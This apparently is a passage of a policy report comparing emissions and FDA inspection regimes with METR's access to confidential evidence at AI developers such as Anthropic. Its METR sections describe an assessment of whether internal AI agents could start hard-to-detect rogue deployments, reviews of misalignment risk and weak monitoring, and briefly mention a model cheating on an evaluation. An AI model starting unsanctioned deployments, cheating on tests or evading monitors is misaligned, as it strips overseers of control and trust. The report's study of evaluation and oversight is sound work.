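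In Europe, an official working group was already preparing road tests for new models before the scandal (ICCT, 2014). The EU began requiring them for newly approved types of car in September 2017. In the meantime, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. According to the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. Many manufacturers argued that a legal exemption covered the software responsible. A road test can't settle that argument, because it measures emissions but can't show why the emission controls were off.

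### Reading the software

Access to the software can help answer that question. Contag and colleagues got Volkswagen's software from a company website for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. They also used leaked technical documents that explained how the engine computer worked. They wrote a program to search for code that compares a car's progress with stored test profiles. It analysed 924 versions of the software, typically in under two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406. In 333 of these, at least one test profile was active.

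This was far quicker than testing hundreds of cars, and it didn't require Volkswagen's cooperation. But the researchers already knew what kind of code to look for. They found a different device in the Fiat 500X by hand. It relied on a timer instead of matching a test schedule, and the search program wasn't designed to find timers. Official tests are short, so a car can pass by keeping its emissions low for the length of a typical test. The researchers also couldn't be completely sure that the leaked documents were genuine, but a regulator could demand the originals from the manufacturer.

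### Did emissions on the road fall?

The cases EPA brought after 2015 show that it became better at finding defeat devices, but they don't measure how much cleaner cars became. That would require road measurements of comparable cars from before and after the change, across a large part of the fleet. The tests by the three European governments provide only a starting point, since they mostly covered cars designed under the old rules. In the United States, ICCT (2020) was still calling for more real-world data five years after the scandal, and it listed whether there were undiscovered defeat devices as an open question.

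## How the US drug regulator inspects and reanalyses company data

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States, works mostly from trials already carried out by the sponsor, the company that runs or pays for a trial and submits its data. Repeating a trial can take years and thousands of patients, whereas engineers could check Volkswagen's official emissions figures by driving three cars on the road. FDA staff recompute results from individual patients' data, and inspectors visit some of the clinics to compare that data with the original records.

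### From the protocol to the decision

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a sponsor has to notify the FDA and submit a protocol. The protocol sets out who can join the trial, what treatment they will get and which outcome the sponsor will use to judge whether the drug works. The sponsor should also finish a statistical plan, which describes the calculations, before it can see which treatment each patient received. Specifying the outcome and calculations in advance makes it harder to pick a favourable outcome afterwards. If an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of looking successful on any one outcome, a sponsor that can choose among five independent outcomes has about a 23% chance of finding at least one success (1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.226).

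Once the trials are over, the sponsor files a marketing application. For each major trial, it includes an electronic dataset of every patient's records and the programs that produced the main results. *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the timetable for brand-name drugs. Reviewers aim to plan their work, including any site visits, within 45 days and to finish the review in ten months, or six for a priority drug. The FDA negotiates these targets with the drug industry, whose fees pay for part of the review.

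At the end of its review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends the sponsor a complete response letter, which withholds approval and lists what more the agency needs.

### Rerunning the analysis

The agency's statisticians can run the sponsor's programs on the sponsor's data to see whether the reported figures really come from it. They learn more by changing the analysis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sponsor reports success rates only for patients who finished the trial:

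| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who started | 200 | 200 |
| Patients who finished | 160 | 180 |
| Patients who improved | 100 | 90 |
| Success rate among those who finished | 62.5% | 50% |
| Success rate among all who started | 50% | 45% |

If the statistician counts dropouts as failures, the drug's advantage falls from 12.5 percentage points to 5. A reviewer with only the sponsor's percentages couldn't have calculated this. METR similarly had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

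Statisticians can also remove one clinic's patients and check whether the result still holds. Suppose 2,000 patients take a drug and 2,000 take a placebo, and 100 die in the drug group and 131 in the placebo group. The p-value is about 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Suppose also that one clinic contributed 100 patients to each group, with 1 death on the drug and 9 on the placebo. Without that clinic, each group has 1,900 patients, with 99 deaths on the drug and 122 on the placebo. The p-value rises to about 0.11, above the threshold.

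*Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) describes a trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in which a site in China had apparently altered patients' records. Without that site's patients, the drug's effect on deaths was no longer statistically significant. The FDA had to consider whether to let the manufacturer claim that apixaban saved lives.

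European regulators have done much less of this. They can ask for patient-level data, but companies normally send the European Medicines Agency (EMA) summaries, or individual patients' data in PDF lists that are hard to analyse, according to the agency's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. In 2022 EMA started a pilot in which companies can volunteer structured data. An interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers only five applications up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83% saw a benefit for assessing drugs, such as having fewer questions to put to the company, but this is weaker evidence than a count of decisions that the data changed.

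EMA's report also found that European regulators needed more expertise in statistical programming and biostatistics, so a right to raw data doesn't help much without staff who can analyze it. The European Commission has proposed making structured data a routine part of new applications. EMA has extended the pilot until further notice.

### Choosing which sites to visit

A statistician who recomputes a result has to assume that the patients existed and that the clinics recorded what happened to them. Only a visit to the clinic can test this directly. A large trial can have hundreds of sites, each led by a clinical investigator, who is usually a doctor. The FDA generally picks three to five sites to visit per application.

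If one of 100 sites is fraudulent and inspectors choose five at random, they have a 5% chance of visiting it. They would have to visit 95 sites to have a 95% chance. Random visits work better against widespread fraud. If ten of the 100 sites are fraudulent, inspectors who visit five have a 42% chance of reaching at least one of them.

The FDA tries to improve these odds with software that ranks investigators on 23 attributes, including the number of patients enrolled, how well the drug appeared to work, severe side effects or deaths, and complaints. Staff then choose which sites to inspect from the ranking. If the software put the fraudulent site among the ten riskiest half the time, and inspectors visited five of those ten, the chance of a visit would rise from 5% to 25%. The FDA can't easily tell how much the real ranking helps unless it also visits some sites at random, because it otherwise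 learns little about those with low scores.

Patient-level data can also help regulators choose which sites to inspect, and 93% of respondents to EMA's survey saw value in using it this way. Referrals about possible violations are another source of leads. The FDA's drug centre receives 600 to 800 a year, most of them reports that the law requires from institutional review boards, the committees that oversee the ethics of trials.

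The FDA inspects a smaller share of foreign sites than of domestic ones. In a subset of brand-name applications, about two thirds of the investigators worked outside the United States, but most of the FDA's visits to investigators were domestic. Officials told GAO that American results show how a drug works alongside American standards of care, and that domestic visits take inspectors less time. These are reasonable priorities, but they make a visit less likely for anyone fabricating data abroad.

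### What inspectors look for

At the clinic, inspectors check whether patients gave consent, met the entry criteria and got the treatment the protocol required. They compare the clinic's records with the forms it used to report results and with the data the sponsor submitted. An archived FDA manual tells inspectors to copy any records that disagree and to report possible fraud to their supervisors, for referral to the agency's criminal investigators. It also tells them not to evaluate the science, which is the reviewers' job.

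Reviewers then put the inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the inspectors found little or nothing wrong. "Voluntary action indicated" means they found problems but the FDA leaves the clinic to correct them. "Official action indicated" means the problems are serious enough for regulatory action. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 classified inspections of clinical investigators, with 484 in the first class, 110 in the second and 15, or 2.5%, in the third.

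Between 2012 and 2020, reviewers chose a milder class for nearly 60% of the inspections that inspectors had recommended for official action. FDA officials told GAO that a clinic may find missing documents after the visit, and that a vaguely worded protocol may leave an inspector with a real concern but no violation. Both explanations are plausible, but four of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed said that they get less time to write up a case for official action, typically five days instead of 30. An overworked inspector may therefore have a reason to recommend the milder class.

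An inspection's class matters less for the drug than for the clinic, because reviewers can act on a worrying finding however the inspection is classified. They can exclude the site's data, test whether the result holds without it, or ask for more information and further inspections. In a preliminary FDA analysis, reviewers recommended such steps for 21% of the brand-name applications that had inspections between 2015 and 2019. Sometimes they reject a whole trial. Inspectors visited 16 sites in RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, and eight were put in the most serious class. Seife found that the FDA judged the entire study unreliable. If the remaining evidence can't show that a drug is safe and effective, the FDA can refuse to approve it.

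The agency can also send an investigator a warning letter or bar them from future trials. An archived FDA enforcement manual also lists seizures, injunctions, fines and prosecution, including under the general law against false statements to the federal government. CenterWatch reported that from 2000 to 2005 the FDA found serious problems at trial sites 348 times but disqualified investigators only 26 times and their data only twice.

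### Ketek and the clinic with no side effects

An FDA review committee had safety concerns about Ketek, an antibiotic made by Aventis (later Sanofi-Aventis), and asked for another trial. The company enrolled 24,000 patients in Study 3014 in only five months and paid doctors $400 for each one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek*. One doctor, Kirkman-Campbell, enrolled 407 patients, more than anyone else in the trial.

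In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), Bart Stupak, who chaired the subcommittee that investigated the case, listed several oddities in this clinic's data. Some signatures on consent forms were blatant forgeries. Every patient had supposedly taken all the medicine. Many had joined within a short time while the office was closed for lunch. The first 300 patients had no adverse events. If even 5% of patients would normally have one, the chance of none in 300 is about one in five million (0.95^300 ≈ 0.0000002). Anyone with the patient-level data could have noticed this without visiting the clinic.

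Aventis had hired a contractor, PPD, to monitor the trial. In February 2002 PPD sent Ann Marie Cisneros to the clinic, and after two days there she feared for the patients' safety. She called Copernicus, the study's institutional review board. Stupak said that Copernicus did nothing, and that all three companies knew of misconduct at the clinic before Aventis submitted its data but did not tell the FDA. Cisneros had testified to Congress a year earlier that both PPD and Aventis knew of discrepancies in the data, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007).

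A routine FDA audit found the fraud. The case shows the value of giving weight to enrolment in a ranking, which would push the trial's busiest clinic towards the top. But the FDA didn't tell its outside advisers about the problems with the study when they met to discuss Ketek in January 2003. Officials later explained that they hadn't wanted to compromise an ongoing investigation, according to Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*. Kirkman-Campbell pleaded guilty in October 2003 and received a 57-month prison sentence in March 2004.

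The FDA approved Ketek in 2004. Officials said that they hadn't relied on Study 3014 and had searched it only for evidence of harm. This is a sensible use of suspect data, because a sponsor has little reason to invent harm, while a lack of harm among invented patients is no evidence of safety. The FDA was less careful in its public statements. In January 2006, after a journal reported serious liver damage in three Ketek patients, one of whom died, the agency was still citing the study in its safety information, as Senator Grassley's office complained in *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study* (2006).

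Excluding one clinic's data would not have made the study reliable. Its 407 patients were only 1.7% of the total, so the overall figures would hardly have changed, and the FDA still wouldn't have known whether other clinics had done the same. Robert West, the criminal investigator on the case, tried in 2003 to persuade FDA managers to look at other sites and eventually at Aventis. The FDA didn't open an investigation of the company until 2006.

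In June 2007 another FDA investigator recommended prosecuting Aventis. The US attorney declined because the FDA hadn't relied on the study and had approved Ketek despite knowing of the investigation, which made a fraud conviction highly unlikely. Disregarding the bad data had protected the FDA's decision about the drug but weakened the case against Aventis.

### Zolgensma and the company that waited

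On 24 May 2019, the FDA approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a leading genetic cause of infant death. On 28 June the manufacturer, Novartis's subsidiary AveXis, told the agency that the application contained manipulated data, according to FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy*. BioCentury's *Case closed* (2020) explains that the manipulated data came from mouse tests of the potency of early production batches.

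MedCity News reported, citing an FDA memo, that AveXis had known about the manipulation since 14 March. The company did not disclose it during the 71 days before the approval or for another 35 days afterwards. A whistleblower had alleged that the manipulation took place at the company's San Diego laboratory, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Decides Against Zolgensma Data Integrity Penalties As Novartis Bureaucratizes AveXis*. FDA inspectors went there in late July and found several instances of manipulation.

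The BMJ reported that the FDA would have delayed the approval while it investigated if it had known about the manipulation earlier. The FDA still left Zolgensma on the market, because the manipulation affected mouse tests that supported the manufacturing process, not the trials in children that showed the therapy's benefits. That was reasonable for the patients, who had a fatal disease and few alternatives.

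The treatment of the company is harder to defend. In August 2019 the FDA raised the possibility of civil or criminal penalties. But *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action* (Brennan, 2020) reports that in March 2020 the agency classified the inspection as "voluntary action indicated" and took no regulatory action. In *AveXis data integrity* (2019), Novartis promised to tell the FDA within five business days of any credible allegation about data in a pending application. A voluntary promise is better than nothing, but a company in the same position could still conclude that reporting a problem promptly would delay its product and that waiting would bring little penalty.

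Visits to clinics could not have exposed this problem, because the data came from the manufacturer's own laboratory. The FDA depended on someone inside the company to report it.

### How many sites the FDA visits

The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) estimated that the FDA inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005, according to *OIG Releases Report of FDA's Oversight of Clinical Trials*. The estimate is rough because the FDA had no complete list of sites, so HHS OIG used a public registry of trials to estimate the total.

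Inspection coverage is higher in trials that lead to an approval. Medical Xpress' *Investigation raises concerns about poor FDA oversight of clinical trials* (2022) reports findings from a BMJ investigation that inspectors visited 9 of the 153 sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial (6%), 10 of Moderna's 99 (10%) and 5 of 73 for the antiviral remdesivir (7%). If one site in a trial were fraudulent and inspectors chose sites at random, these percentages would also be their chances of visiting it.

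The FDA's inspections of clinical research peaked in 2017 and then fell by nearly half, which officials blamed on the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. Numbers have since recovered, with classified inspections of clinical investigators rising from 437 in fiscal year 2021 to 681 in 2023 before slipping to 609 in 2024. Across the whole monitoring programme, which also covers sponsors, review boards and laboratories, the FDA carried out more than 1,000 inspections in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*. All ten of the programme's warning letters in 2025 went to investigators rather than sponsors.

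The agency is also changing how it inspects. In December 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on these inspections, which covers remote assessments as well as site visits. Since 2025 it has given remote assessments classifications similar to those for inspections, though it says the two aren't equivalent. In August 2026 it announced a more "risk-informed" approach to inspections across the agency (FDA, 2026). A month later, FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026) described good clinical practice, the standard for running trials, as the foundation of the agency's decisions at a time when research is increasingly global. It is too early to know whether any of this has made the agency better at detecting false data.

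### What the public learns

Serious inspection findings rarely reach the journals where doctors read about trials. Seife, a journalism researcher at New York University, collected documents on 421 inspections that the FDA had put in its most serious class. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that Seife could identify only 101. He could link specific violations to 57 published trials, and in 22 of these the FDA had cited researchers for false information.

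The 57 trials had produced 78 journal articles, and only three mentioned the problems. In 59 cases the FDA had finished its inspection at least six months before publication, so timing doesn't explain the omissions. Seife also found no later corrections or retractions that mentioned the violations. One article on a stem cell treatment for poor circulation in the legs reported that every patient had noticed major improvement, but according to an FDA document, one of them had a foot amputated two weeks after the treatment.

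Seife's sample includes only trials that he could identify despite the redactions, so the 4% may not hold for all trials with serious findings. A violation at one site also doesn't necessarily make the whole result wrong. But the FDA typically excludes that site's data when it judges a drug, while a doctor reading the journal may see a result that still includes the data.

Secrecy caused similar trouble with Cetero, a company that tested drugs for other firms and admitted misconduct. Some of its suspect research appeared in journals, and one editor did not know that anyone had questioned the tests, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. The FDA said that legal protections limited what it could disclose, and that it was hard to explain why problems that looked serious had turned out not to endanger patients.

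The FDA promises more openness in an October 2026 plan that covers complete response letters and inspection records (Studna, 2026, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*). If it publishes those records with the trial names visible, other researchers could repeat Seife's study on a much larger scale, though journals would still have to correct the articles.

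### Which of these powers AI evaluators have

The FDA has a legal right to inspect the people and companies that run drug trials, although no law requires it to visit any particular site. During the pandemic, inspectors had to request documents remotely, and some told GAO that the delay gave a site time to edit its records or create new ones. AISI and CAISI can't enter a developer's offices or demand its logs. The European AI Office can legally demand access to models, while METR has read confidential company records only with the developers' consent.

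Inspections also depend on researchers keeping records. Researchers testing a new drug have to keep theirs and show them to the FDA. The rules for most studies of generic drugs, which compare how the body absorbs the copy and the original, don't specifically require researchers to keep study records or follow the protocol, so inspectors often can't cite a violation when they find poor work. The FDA has planned to fix this since 2020, but by early 2024 it had postponed its draft rules five times. AISI and CAISI have no record-keeping rule to enforce, so they may never learn of an unfavourable test if the developer deletes the transcripts.

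Penalties for false data are in practice the weakest of the FDA's advantages, since neither Aventis nor AveXis was prosecuted over the data it submitted. The law against false statements to the federal government isn't specific to drugs, so it could in principle apply to a developer that knowingly lied to CAISI. It would do little against a developer that left something out of a voluntary submission.

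The power to withhold approval probably does more to make sponsors cooperate. A drug company that refuses to hand over its patient-level data can't sell the drug, just as Volkswagen couldn't sell its 2016 diesels without a certificate. AISI and CAISI can't stop a developer from releasing a model, so they have much less leverage to get its raw results.

Even with all these powers, an AI evaluator would usually lack a separate source to compare with the developer's submission. FDA inspectors can check a sponsor's submission against patients' original records, which usually stay at hospitals or clinics that the sponsor doesn't own. An AI developer usually holds both its internal test results and the logs behind them, as AveXis did with its mouse data. An evaluator can partly make up for this by rerunning the tests on the model, which is far easier than repeating a trial with 24,000 patients.

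## METR's checks of confidential evidence at Anthropic and other developers

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, can't force a company to open its records as the FDA can, but developers have voluntarily shown it more and more of them. By late 2026, a METR team had almost the same access to Anthropic's systems as some of the company's own staff. METR's work gives an idea of what a government evaluator could learn with similar access, and how much it could then tell the public.

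### From short tests to a desk at Anthropic

METR began by testing models before release. Under its old name, ARC Evals, it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. A year later, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR seemed to have had no special access to any model since those tests.

Such tests are still short. In 2026, METR had endpoint access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for even their lowest level of access.

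Companies also had a say in what METR published. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. For the earlier test of GPT-5, METR's Sato listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong. METR had cut some details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, but readers could not check that.

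In October 2025 METR published the first of several reviews of Anthropic reports arguing that the company's models pose little risk. The first report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR (2025) got more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review were revised several times as a result. For the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer who has both versions can judge whether the removed passages would change a reader's mind.

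Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, partly on the basis of a survey of staff who used the model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's size and framing, and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research.

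Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

METR staff have also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Then, on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members use company hardware and desks, and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

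### Four developers in one assessment

A developer's staff can use its best models long before the public can, so a test tied to a release may come too late. METR (2025) therefore planned to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the industry.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May.

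METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing or permitting it. It looked at what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might try them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

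None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. This gave METR more editorial freedom than it had in the OpenAI tests, but METR described several ways the companies could still affect the report.

Any company could leave without METR announcing it, as long as the company had not yet approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether METR started with more than four companies. The company with the most worrying evidence would have had the strongest reason to leave, and its absence could make the industry look safer than it is.

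Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. METR was also fairly reluctant to object to redactions, because it depends on good working relationships with the companies.

The same concern affected what METR wrote. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Any careful author cuts weak claims, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back may require stronger evidence for criticism than for praise. METR stands by its conclusions and says that future assessments need clearer rules on what companies must disclose.

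### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's longest published investigation at a single company examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI systems help build better ones, progress could keep accelerating, and evaluators would have less and less time to test each model.

METR's review of Anthropic took a team equal to about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and data on training methods, computing power and staffing. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

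METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared two growth rates:

speed-up = growth in the score per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year from March 2024 to October 2025

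The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As a hypothetical example, a score that had been rising by 10 points a year would now rise by 19.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. When METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, its results ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

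With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 is a poorer guide to its progress.

An outsider would have struggled to get the same result from public data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models' scores could also be explained by a one-time jump in progress with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models' scores don't fit that explanation, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

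But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. Its estimate is closer to a reanalysis than a replication, because METR could recompute the growth rate from Anthropic's scores but couldn't freely repeat the tests that produced them. If Anthropic had switched to a better harness after October 2025, for example, the scores would have risen faster even if the models hadn't improved any faster.

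METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI contributes 0.8 of the 1.0 that a doubling adds to the old pace, so without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though it thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is the least certain of METR's main figures because METR can't observe how fast Anthropic would progress without AI.

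### What Anthropic wrote in public and in private

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

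METR also did its own calculation with the private figures. One leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, so METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate. But someone who read only that wording might have imagined a figure such as 1.5, and couldn't have known that the company thought the true figure might already have passed 2. METR's later figure of 1.9 doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because it covers every cause of faster progress, while the August statement was about AI's contribution.

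The difference affects how close Anthropic was to its own warning levels. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

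### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

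METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers have a rough idea of what is missing. METR warns that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can dispute the 1.9 figure because METR explains how it got it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, which may be its most important finding for governments. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

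Anthropic's reason for withholding the details isn't purely commercial, because if they would help rivals build better models sooner, publishing them could add to the acceleration that METR was measuring. But outsiders can't check whether each redacted detail would help rivals in this way.

Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their verdicts. Cotra wrote that other scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to spot an evaluator that is incompetent or too friendly to the company. Cotra accepted that some redactions are unavoidable, but the November assessment still fell far short of Cotra's standard for the evidence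 that mattered most to METR.

Some indirect evidence suggests that METR didn't simply find what it expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of METR's technical staff had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but thought the US Congress should subpoena the company for the full report.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gave Anthropic a week to hand over the complete text of METR's safety report or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

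White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to disclose the missing information in a letter of 4 December headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

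Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing the material but doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. This answers Anthropic's stated reason well, because rivals would learn nothing unless the committee leaked the report. Anthropic could reasonably ask how the committee would protect the report. The committee would also need technical advisers to interpret evidence that METR's own researchers found ambiguous.

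### Anthropic's claims about misalignment

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised the rating because of uncertainty, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

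Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its case with eight claims. It argues, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that the "low" rating was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about more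 capable models.

The private version of the report also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and they still can't see the examples.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and didn't have the access the company announced on 15 October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made a few small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. A veto can make reviewers cautious even if the company never uses it, but the bluntness of this review suggests the veto had little effect here.

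Anthropic also had an AI model check for omissions. The Next Web reports that the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Claude's response began with a note about its conflict of interest. An AI model can search far more records than a person in that time, but if Claude were misaligned, its review would be least reliable on the subject of this report.

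### The terms of METR's work

METR's agreements have given companies very different degrees of control over what it publishes.

| Work | What METR could use | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test, 2025 | The model and sensitive information, under a non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models, raw chains of thought, non-public information | Companies could withdraw silently or redact their own information, but couldn't veto the report |
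| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic had veto and redaction rights and used neither |
| Research speed assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the key evidence |
| Employee-like access, announced October 2026 | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team | Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis |

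METR's current terms, set out in October 2026, allow it to state whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This is better than silent redaction, but the terms don't limit how much a company can remove. Ending a company's right to veto a report matters less if the company can still remove the evidence.

Anthropic wants evaluators with expertise in how tests of advanced models can go wrong. They should also be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR.

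METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for protecting companies' secrets. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies still have some reason to worry, because an evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key in March and could use it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they got no sensitive information in either case.

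Other critics worry that METR is too close to the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small, lacks independence, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work.

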